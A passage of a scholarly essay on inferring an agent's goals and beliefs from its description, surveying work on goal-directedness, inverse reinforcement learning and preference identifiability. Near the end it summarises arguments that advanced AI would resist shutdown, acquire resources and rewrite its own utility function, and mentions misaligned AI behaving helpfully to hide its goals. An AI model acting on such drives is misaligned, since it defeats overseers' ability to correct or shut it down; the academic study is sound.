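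He then showed that this was not enough. Suppose the rock contains a reliable clock and a dial-like part that keeps its initial setting. Let each dial setting stand for a different starting state of the program. The clock reading and dial setting together determine which state the program should be in, so an observer can label each combination with that state. If the dial had started at another setting, the labels would still have come out in the right order.

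Chalmers blocked this by requiring the system to have a separate physical part for each component of the computational state, with the parts affecting one another as the program specifies. A computer that runs the parcel program stores the probability of loss in one place and the utility of loss in another, and a change to either changes the sum. Neither the rock nor the table of saved routes has such parts. So this criterion can distinguish programs that compute the same function, which is what Nesov's analyst needs.

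Chalmers accepted that a system can run many programs at once. A brain, for example, may fit both a description in terms of single neurons and a simpler one in terms of whole regions. Anyone looking for a system's preferences still has to choose which level of description to use.

### The intentional stance, and its inversion

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He distinguished three ways of predicting a system. We can work from the laws of physics (the physical stance), from what its designer built it to do (the design stance), or by treating it as a rational agent that will do whatever its beliefs and desires make sensible (the intentional stance). Few people could predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits, but anyone who knows the game can predict that it will take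 an undefended queen.

This stance runs from a goal to behaviour. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, used Bayes' theorem to run it backwards. His worlds are cellular automata, in which every cell is in one of finitely many states and a fixed rule determines the next state of the whole. No cell carries the label "agent", so the analyst has to find the agents as well as their goals. A structure is a pattern of states on some finite set of cells, and a utility function assigns a number to each complete history of the world. The probability that a structure *str*, existing at time step i, has the utility function u is:

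P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i).

P(str@i | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent would choose this structure at that time if it wanted to maximise u. P(u) is the prior plausibility of the utility function u, which is higher for functions with short descriptions. P(str@i) is the sum of P(str@i | u) × P(u) over all utility functions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities of the utility functions add up to 1.

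Here is an invented case. A structure occupies ten cells, each on or off, so there are 1,024 possible patterns. Suppose that 16 of these, including the actual one, keep the neighbouring region empty. Consider only three utility functions, with a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus the length of their description in bits:

| Utility function | Length in bits | P(str@i \| u) | Product | Posterior |
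|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between all histories | 2 | 1/1,024 | 4/16,384 | 19% |
| Keep the neighbouring region empty | 6 | 1/16 | 16/16,384 | 76% |
| Make exactly this pattern exist | 14 | 1 | 1/16,384 | 5% |

The last function fits the structure perfectly, like the trivial utility function that rewards a system for whatever it does. It still loses, because it has to specify all ten cells and so has a long description. Now suppose that 512 of the patterns keep the region empty. An agent with that goal would then have had much less reason to pick this pattern, and the posterior probability of the goal falls to 9%. Oesterheld makes the same point about entropy, which increases around almost any structure, so an increase is little evidence that a structure wants one. (Vanessa Kosoy's later measure of agency also gives little credit for results that most behaviour would achieve.)

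The simplicity prior helps less when the structure is simple. If all ten cells are on, the goal "make exactly this pattern exist" might take only 6 bits to describe. With the other figures as in the table, that goal's posterior probability would be 93%, so the most probable goal of a uniform block would be to exist as a uniform block. Oesterheld had a similar worry, that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the calculation.

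The formula may also find a designer's goal instead of the agent's own. Oesterheld equates "u is the goal of the structure" with "maximising u was the goal of an entity that chose the structure". For the blue-minimising robot, this points to the builders' purpose. The formula assigns the same goal to the parcel program and its table of saved routes, because a designer who cared about parcels would find them equally useful. A human body is well suited to leaving descendants, so the formula might ascribe that goal to someone who has decided not to have children. A theory of ideal successors needs the person's own standard, and an imagined designer's goal may be a poor substitute.

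We cannot yet settle such cases by calculation with this method, because the sum covers every possible utility function and the simplicity prior is incomputable. P(str@i | u) also requires an account of rational choice, and Oesterheld notes that causal and evidential decision theory give different accounts. The analyst therefore has to assume how the agent decides before working out what it values, although extraction was supposed to find both.

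### Agents and devices on a grid

Bayes' theorem can also help decide whether a system is an agent. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two explanations of a system's behaviour. A device maps inputs to outputs, whereas an agent chooses outputs to maximise a utility function. Their informal examples come from Dennett. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path better than the hypothesis that the stone wants to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why the path curves. A thermostat is about as easy to describe either way. Describing AlphaGo's policy network, which selects moves in Go, as a device requires a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the agent description, "it wants to win", is short.

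To make the comparison precise, they average over many possible devices to get the probability M_d of the observed outputs, given the inputs, if the system is a device. They average over many possible goals to get the corresponding probability M_g if it is an agent. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, then:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

They tried this on a simulated grid with walls, four coloured balloons and a triangle that can move up, down, left or right. Described as a device, the triangle chooses each move based on the kind of cell in front of it and its previous move. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. Described as an agent, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route but makes a wrong move some fraction of the time. The average covers all values of that fraction.

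The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
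| Changed its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon favours the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. The roundabout route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it favours the agent explanation by nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple device would be unlikely to get there at all. So the method can identify a goal even when the system pursues it badly, which partly answers Dai's worry about errors. But it treats every wrong move as random, so it would misread a person who makes the same mistake every time.

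The verdict also depends on which agents the observer considers. The table's score for the triangle that changed its target is based on agents that can switch goals. If agents must keep one goal throughout, the agent score rises to 92.1 and the observer favors the device explanation. The observer also could not have classified the wall-follower as an agent that wants to avoid walls, because the balloons were the only available goals.

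Orseau and colleagues identify a difficulty with removing this dependence by including every computable device, weighted by the simplicity of its program. Some of those devices contain a complete planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits, however long it acts. They suggest a prior that also penalises slow programs. But the agent explanation isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so everything may then look like an agent. They propose to compensate by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description. None of this is a problem for their account, because they present the result as the subjective probability of an observer with particular background knowledge. It is more of a problem for reflective decision theory, which needs the system's type to be a fact about the system.

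### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Like Chalmers's answer to Putnam, this definition depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may stop the flow perfectly, and someone who watches only what it does could conclude that it is an agent whose goal is to block the pipe. But the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it does not meet the definition. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues use this example against the approach of Orseau and colleagues. They also point out that a system with a single yes-or-no decision produces too little behaviour for any goal to shorten its description.

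Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse heads left or right, but slips on ice and ends up on the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. The experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse starts heading left, its decision rule depends on where the cheese is. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way should also reverse its choice.

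Further experiments can separate the mouse's ends from its means. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese equally often wherever it stands, and the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Porter wanted to find the human analogues of terminal values, and this test is at least an experimental criterion for them.

Kenton and colleagues turn the procedure into algorithms. For each pair of variables, the experimenter changes how one works, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the other responds. The resulting diagram shows which variables are decisions and which are utilities. The researchers prove that it is correct under five assumptions, including that every agent maximises expected utility in every variation of the experiment, and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic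 way. Detecting a decision requires less, though it may produce false positives. People would usually pass the test for decisions, because they change their behaviour when told that its consequences have changed. But the algorithms are guaranteed to find the right utilities only for agents already known to be expected-utility maximisers.

Some familiar systems fail this test. If somebody replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) once the training has stopped. The blue-minimising robot fails for the same reason, since it keeps firing at the hologram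 although its laser no longer destroys anything.

The test gives a less clear result for the table of saved routes. The table contains an answer to every traffic report, so it changes roads when a report lists the motorway as dangerous. If the motorway becomes dangerous in a way the reports do not cover, the table fails to adapt, but so does the original program. The experiments cover many more conditions than ordinary observation does, but they may still miss a difference in how a system produces its behaviour.

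The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, the algorithms identify the mouse's position as its utility. Leaving out a decision can make them classify the variables it affects as decisions instead. In one common design for reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how good they are. The algorithms find two agents with different utilities in a detailed model of this system, but a coarser model with one agent is also accurate. By contrast, when a human and a robot share one utility function, the algorithms wrongly merge them into a single agent. A brain could raise both difficulties, and an analyst deriving the person's ideal successor has to know whether it contains one agent or several.

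### Measuring goal-directedness

Later researchers tried to measure how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying systems as agents or non-agents. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a particular utility function than by guessing at random.

A competent agent and a clumsy one can have the same goal, so they construct a model for every level of success. Each model achieves a given expected utility but is otherwise as random as possible. The system's score is the accuracy of the best of these models minus the accuracy of random guessing:

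score = E[log P_model(act) − log(1 / number of available acts)].

If a mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time, the best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the model's predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two acts.

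Rescaling the utility function does not change the score, and a system that cannot affect a utility function scores zero for it. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, though they mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score. Anyone deriving a successor would have to make this correction, because otherwise they might improve the mouse's ability to get the cheese it avoids.

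If the utility function is unknown, one can search a set of candidates for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. If the candidates are unrestricted, they include a trivial function that rewards whatever the system does, which gives the maximum score to any system that always acts the same way in the same situation. The measure still excludes some systems, since one that chooses entirely at random scores zero for every function. The analyst has to decide which candidates to allow.

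Some recent work rejects behavioural measures altogether. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour then becomes the criterion for agency. A system that merely imitates an agent would count as one, so the paper recommends examining the underlying mechanisms. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason to examine a system's internals as well. A capable AI system with the wrong goals may behave helpfully because doing so serves those goals, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable.

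*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by probing internal states for goals. It recommends modelling goal-directedness as something that emerges in changing systems of several agents. The grid experiments do not refute this argument, since each depended on a list of goals or variables that a researcher had chosen. But some lists are better than others, since one that includes the cheese lets any observer predict the mouse better than one that leaves it out. It remains doubtful whether prediction always favours a single description of a human being.

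### Recovering an agent's model of the world

Extracting an agent from a description also requires finding its beliefs. Savage's theorem recovers these only from a ranking of every possible act. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent's policy is enough to recover them, if the agent will pursue any goal from a suitable set.

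The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see the current state, and the probabilities of moving between states do not change over time. The agent receives goals that may each require a sequence of up to n steps. It must achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability of success, so δ limits how far it can fall short.

The proof gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, so its choice shows which way is more likely to succeed. Suppose a courier must send 100 parcels by the motorway. It can succeed either by losing at most k of them or by losing more than k, but it must commit to one of these with its first act. A good courier bets on losing more than k when k is very small, and on losing at most k when k is large. If it switches at around k = 10, its policy contains the information that the motorway loses about 10%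 of parcels, whether or not that number appears in its code.

For a transition with a true probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.1, n = 101 and a perfect agent, the bound is about 0.04. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bound rises to 0.06. Long sequences of goals therefore reveal an accurate model even when the agent often fails. But the model may be poor for rare events. With P = 0.001 and a perfect agent, the bound is about 0.0045, more than four times P.

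Richens and colleagues also prove that the method cannot work for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next act. Such an agent's policy can be optimal without containing any information about the transition probabilities. This result is relevant to systems like the blue-minimising robot, which reacts to each image as it comes.

They tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and less general agents, and needs only goals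 built from two different subgoals.

The theorem recovers how the world actually works because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the actual world. An analyst studying a mistaken agent would instead want the agent's own model of the world. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers this model if the agent acts nearly optimally according to it. This assumption is weaker than Savage's, but it still excludes people whose actions fit their beliefs badly.

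The procedure also requires the analyst to set the agent's goals and to know what they are. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for the complementary problem of inferring the goal from the policy and a model of the world. Someone who has only the policy cannot use either method, and the planner–reward theorem shows that many combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them can produce the same policy. Setting goals is even harder with human subjects, because an experimenter can ask a person to lose more than ten parcels but cannot stop her from caring about them.

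## Why a description may not settle what the agent values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an analyst who could predict what a person would do in every possible situation still could not work out from that alone what she values. They divide a person into two parts. A reward function R represents what she values by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each act in each state. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all her skill, biases and blind spots. The analyst knows only her policy π. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

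The argument against extraction has four premises:

1. Behaviour results from a planner and a reward function, and the analyst observes only the resulting policy.
2. For every reward function, some planner turns it into that policy.
3. Some badly wrong pairs are about as simple as the simplest compatible pair.
4. The analyst may use only observation and simplicity to choose between pairs.

The analyst therefore has no adequate grounds for picking the right reward function. The second premise is easy to prove, because a planner can ignore the reward it is given and always return π.

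### Readings that always fit

Three degenerate pairs of planner and reward are compatible with any policy π. The first combines a perfect planner with a version of Shah's trivial utility function. This reward gives 1 to the act the person picks in each state and 0 to every other act. The second combines the negative of that reward with a perverse planner, which always picks the act with the lowest reward. The third combines a reward of 0 everywhere with a planner that returns π whatever the reward.

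A chess player works through 100 puzzles, each with one winning move and one losing move, and picks the losing move in 80 of them.

| Reading | What she values | Her mistakes | What her ideal successor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak player | Winning | 80 | Wins all 100 |
| Skilled loser | Losing | 20 | Loses all 100 |
| Tailored reward | Making exactly the moves she makes | 0 | Makes the same moves |
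| Perverse planner | Avoiding exactly the moves she makes | 100 | Makes the other move each time, so wins 80 |
| Indifference | Nothing | 0 | Anything at all |

Negating both the planner and the reward turns a weak player who is trying to win into a skilled player who is trying to lose, without changing the moves. Suppose a planner p produces the policy π from the reward R. The planner −p reverses the sign of its reward and then does what p would do, so given −R it also produces π. Therefore, for every explanation of a person's behaviour, there is another that attributes the opposite values to her and predicts the same acts.

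More experiments do not distinguish the ordinary reading from the negated one. Offering the player $100 for each win would expose deliberate losing only if we could assume she likes money. If she starts winning, the negated reading is that she dislikes both money and winning, and that her planner pursues whatever she dislikes.

A helper who acts on a mistaken account of an agent's values can fall far short of what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function. For example, a helper who wins 50 puzzles and loses 50 falls halfway short whether the player wanted to win or to lose.

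### Why simplicity does not choose between them

When many explanations fit, people usually apply Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. In their proof, they compare the degenerate pairs with the simplest compatible pair, whichever pair that is.

With a few extra instructions, the shortest program that outputs the simplest planner-reward pair can apply the planner to the reward and output the policy instead. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One such pair combines a tailored reward, which gives 1 to the act the policy picks and 0 to the rest, with a planner that picks the act with the highest reward. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits.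 The pair with the opposite values also takes little extra code, since it needs only two minus signs.

The proof requires a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the right pair and every other pair takes a billion bits. Penalising slow programs does not help, because a planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy.

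However, this proves less than the paper's title suggests. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, even 20 extra bits would make a degenerate pair about a million times less probable than the simplest pair. So if the right pair were the simplest, Occam's razor could still select it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the right pair of planner and reward function is not the simplest pair that fits the agent's policy. One reason they give is that the right planner would have to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains the prices people would pay, but the right pair must also divide each price into taste and bias, which looks like additional information.

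The division between tastes and biases may not be additional information, though. A brain is complicated, and the shortest way to generate its behaviour might be to simulate the tastes and biases that produced it. In that case, the shortest description of the policy would already include the division. Nobody has shown whether this is true.

The problem of the skilled loser remains either way. Which twin has the shorter program may depend on whether the programming language makes it easier to pick the highest number or the lowest, which has nothing to do with what the player wants.

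### Weaker ambiguities when the planner is known

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually avoid this problem by assuming a planner. They suppose the agent acts optimally, or optimally apart from random errors. The 2024 paper *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* makes the assumption explicit by defining a "behavioural model" as a function from rewards to policies, which is a planner.

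Some ambiguity remains even then. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that infinitely many reward functions may fit one policy in a given environment. Some differ only in scale, which is as harmless here as it is for utility functions, but others represent different preferences.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much a policy leaves ambiguous about what an agent values when the agent usually picks good acts but sometimes picks worse ones. The agent picks an act with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the value of taking the act and continuing from there, and λ sets how random the agent's choices are. Suppose λ is 1 and a driver takes the motorway three times as often as the back road. Q is then higher for the motorway by ln 3, or about 1.10. But the policy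 does not determine how much of this difference comes from the drive itself and how much from where it leads.

In general, the reward functions that fit a policy π are those of the form:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over all next states s′.

Here T is the probability of moving to state s′, γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one, and v can assign any values to the states. An agent with 20 states and 5 acts has 100 unknown rewards. Its policy provides 80 independent numbers, so 20 remain undetermined, one for each state.

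A second set of observations can remove this freedom. Suppose the driver's journey ends on arrival, and let r be the motorway's advantage as a drive and w the advantage of its destination. If γ is 0.9, then r + 0.9w = 1.10. Suppose γ then falls to 0.5 and the driver takes the motorway only twice as often as the back road, so r + 0.5w = 0.69. Solving the two equations gives w ≈ 1.01 and r ≈ 0.19, so most of the motorway's appeal comes from its destination. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same agent under two different values of γ, or in sufficiently different environments, determines every reward up to a constant.

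This works only if the observer assumes the right planner. An observer who applies the same formula to the chess player and treats all the puzzles as alike will infer from her 80 losing moves and 20 winning ones that she prefers losing by ln 4, or about 1.39. If she wants to win but keeps missing the same kind of move, that estimate is precise but has the wrong sign.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat errors in the assumed planner as a separate problem from ambiguity. They consider it practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture the real relationship between human preferences and behaviour, so some error is to be expected.

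Newer results show how much depends on these assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent's choices alone do not determine its rewards, beliefs and discount factor together. Researchers who already know the reward, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, can sometimes recover the beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to act well. If observers know only that its average shortfall approaches zero over time, they can infer its preferred act in each state but can draw no general conclusion about how it ranks the others. They can bound the error in their estimate of the whole reward function if they assume the agent errs in the way Cao and colleagues describe. Similar ambiguities arise in games, and *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) reduces them by putting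 a nearly optimal opponent in different environments.

Another approach is to accept the ambiguity and act cautiously. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) collect all the reward functions that fit the evidence and maximise performance under the worst of them. This is sensible if the set is small. But if the planner is unknown, the set contains every reward function and its opposite, so a cautious helper has little guidance about which outcomes to promote.

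### Adding assumptions about how people err

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves respond by giving up the fourth premise. They call for "normative assumptions", which concern what people value or what counts as a mistake and cannot come from observation alone. They think people must already share such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's aims and errors.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong 2020) gives as one example the assumption that people are at least weakly rational. This rules out the perverse planner. Applied to the 100 puzzles alone, it also counts against the weak player, who does worse than a coin toss, and in favour of the skilled loser. To conclude that the player is weak, as we ordinarily would, we need another assumption, perhaps that people who sit down to solve chess puzzles usually want to solve them.

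Armstrong does not know how many such additions a learning algorithm would need. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases are enough for the algorithm to form the right general categories, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias. Without those categories, such texts only give it more examples of behaviour. If a player writes "I want to win", that is just another action, and the algorithm may treat her words as we treat a dishonest politician's speech.

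In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too closely mixed for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong argues that the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, is formally similar to a taste. Hindsight bias and racial bias resemble neither anchoring nor each other. In this scenario, the algorithm will make mistakes in cases its examples don't cover, and greater intelligence will not correct them because the examples don't specify what a correct answer would be.

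In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Preferences should affect both, whereas many biases affect one more than the other. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences. The comparison may well mean the analyst needs fewer assumptions, but counting the difference as bias is still an assumption. If someone praises opera but watches football, the bias could be in what they praise rather than in what they watch.

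Reflective decision theory also has to explain where the assumptions come from, because the standard for a successor was supposed to be the agent's own. We could ask people which of their choices were mistakes, but their answers are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's work on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of them. An analyst could therefore extract different values from the same person before and after the argument. (Armstrong's later programme tries to combine many such context-bound preferences into one utility function, as *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* explains.)

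### Looking inside the agent

The theorem concerns policies, but a complete description of a brain or program contains much more than its policy. If a scan shows that the chess player has no stored list of moves, we can reject the idea that she is following one. Chalmers's criterion for identifying the program a system runs can also help, even when two programs behave identically.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this possibility in an appendix with a poker game. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and calculate that he probably lacks the tens. Or she may be in love with Bob, judge from his manner that he has them, and want to flatter him by letting him win.

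Each version of Alice has a short program. The money program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above 0.5. The love program estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Anyone who can read the code can apparently tell which Alice is playing.

This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Suppose the number in the love program is really the chance that Bob will win. The same code then describes an Alice who wants the money and thinks Bob is bluffing. Relabelling one variable changes both her belief and her desire, but not her behaviour or the structure of the program.

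So the ambiguity returns for internal parts, but is less severe. An analyst could watch the number over many hands and see whether it rises when Alice is about to win or when Bob is. This would show which label is correct if Alice's estimates are mostly accurate, which is a fairly modest assumption.

It is harder to decide which part of an agent is its reward. For the parcel program, we could define utility as whatever number the program maximizes, which excludes perverse planners by definition. But for the smoker who wants to be rid of her craving, that definition may count the craving as her utility, since her actions serve it. We might also require preferences to change more slowly than beliefs, or restrict the labels by the brain's causal structure, as June Ku does. Each condition excludes some wrong answers but relies on a view of what preferences are, and the analyst cannot get that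 view from the brain without already having some way to interpret the brain.

### The analogy with physical laws

Vanessa Kosoy was more optimistic about extraction. In an online discussion, she imagined a species of intelligent aliens, the Zerg, whose values and biases differ from ours but who cooperate fully with human researchers. She thought that thousands of brilliant people, working over many generations, would probably come to understand what the Zerg value. If we could then do the same for a second and a third species, the work would begin to resemble discovering physical laws.

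Solomonoff induction is a mathematical model of that kind of discovery. It starts with every computable hypothesis, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and discards those that predict wrongly. Kosoy expected that someone could specify and automate the discovery of values in a similar way. The alternative seemed to be that only a Zerg could ever know what a Zerg values. By the same reasoning, no human could know what another human values, even approximately.

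The main weakness of the analogy is that an analyst who mistakes a weak player for a skilled loser may never make a wrong prediction that reveals the mistake, whereas a physicist with the wrong theory can expect to make one eventually. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was willing to assume that the AI had powerful inference, but asked what problem it should apply it to. Kosoy replied that she had not meant that Solomonoff induction alone would be enough. She expected to find a rigorous definition of an agent's values later, and thought that any reasonable definition would give similar results.

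A defender of the analogy can point out that physics has degenerate explanations too. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions. One could instead suppose that there were no initial conditions and that the only law is a complete list of everything that happens. This fits every event, but it gives absurd answers about what would have happened otherwise, such as that publishing nuclear launch codes would have made no difference. If physicists can avoid such explanations by looking for simple theories, perhaps psychologists can too.

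A physicist can set up new initial conditions and watch the same laws act on them, but nobody can replace the chess player's reward function and see what the same planner does with the new one. We can ask her to lose on purpose, but we can learn about her planner from the result only if we assume she wants to do as we ask.

Kosoy's researchers might still succeed, especially if the Zerg explained themselves well. But the researchers would bring human assumptions about what counts as a goal or a mistake, which may suit some species better than others. To automate their work, someone would have to write those assumptions down.

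Nesov had conceded something similar about his own proposal. Another LessWrong participant asked how anyone could find the right method for extracting our preferences if those preferences determine which method is right, and we cannot know them precisely until we have extracted them. Nesov answered that the choice of method is a bet, because no universal method interprets every agent as that agent would prefer, and so the designers have to make a good enough guess.

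If he is right, extraction is a function E(D, N), where N stands for the analyst's assumptions, rather than the function E(D) that a theory of ideal successors was supposed to provide. Two analysts could then agree on every fact about a brain and still derive different successors.

Nesov hoped there might be a good way to verify the result. An obvious test is whether an agent with the extracted preferences would approve of the method that produced them. But the chess player with the tailored reward could easily pass, because judged by that reward she has never made a bad move and has nothing to correct.

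## Which successor an agent would choose for itself

Suppose we already know an agent's type and traits. We can then ask what it would build if it could replace itself. For an expected-utility maximiser, the answer follows from a short calculation. Let u be its utility function, and let B be a possible successor that may face any of several situations s. The agent values B at:

V(B) = Σ P(s) × EU(the act B picks in s), summed over all situations s,

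where it works out each expected utility with its own u. A successor that also maximises u picks the act with the highest expected utility in every situation, so no other successor can have a higher V. The calculation assumes that the agent can predict what B would do, and that B affects the world only through its acts.

The agent still has reason to improve everything else. The parcel program that assigns −10 to a lost parcel uses the back road, with an expected utility of 7. Suppose it could add a sensor that detects each morning whether the parcel would be lost on the motorway. It would then take the back road on the 10% of days when the parcel would be lost and the motorway on the others. Its expected utility would rise to 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.5.

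Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions. A change to an agent's own software affects everything it does afterwards, so a slight error in its goals could be very harmful by its present standards. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he inferred that such a system would study itself closely before changing anything and would want to state its goals explicitly. It would also acquire resources, and it would resist being turned off because, for example, an unplugged chess robot can't play chess.

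Omohundro thought that agents of other types would turn themselves into maximisers, because inconsistent preferences can make an agent waste its resources. Competitors and natural selection remove only weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting, but a self-improving AI could look for all its possible weaknesses and repair any that don't take too many resources to fix. This argument has the same gap that Shah found in other arguments from consistency. An agent that cares about whole histories may not regard its behaviour as wasteful.

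Omohundro also described three exceptions to the rule that an agent keeps its utility function. One is an agent whose utility function rewards it for storing a different one. Another is an agent that deletes parts of its utility function it expects never to use, because it needs the memory they take up. The third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is an agent that makes itself value revenge, even when revenge harms it, and shows this to its rivals so that they will leave it alone. He noted that all three depend on the utility function being a physical thing. They therefore violate the assumption that a successor matters only through its acts.

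### Foreseeing the change

Even when that assumption holds, whether an agent keeps its utility function depends on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that, at each step, acts in the world and chooses its utility function for the next step. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can give itself a utility function that assigns 1, the maximum, to everything.

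"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" compares three ways an agent could evaluate modifying itself. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future by the utility function it will have then. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its current utility function, but predicts that it will go on choosing as it does now even if it modifies itself. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts how the modified agent would choose.

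Suppose the agent in the example plays one game per step, gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the previous one. It now wins half its games. If it stopped caring about its moves after the current game, it would win only a tenth of the later ones.

| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
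| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The weights add up to 10, so winning half the games is worth 5. The hedonistic agent expects to value every step at 1 after the rewrite, for a total of 10. The realistic agent expects 0.5 from the current game and 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 from the rest, for a total of 1.4.

Everitt and colleagues proved general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the constant utility function is always optimal. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal under its original utility function. In 2012, Bill Hibbard had proved only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, which does not rule out other optimal policies that make harmful changes.

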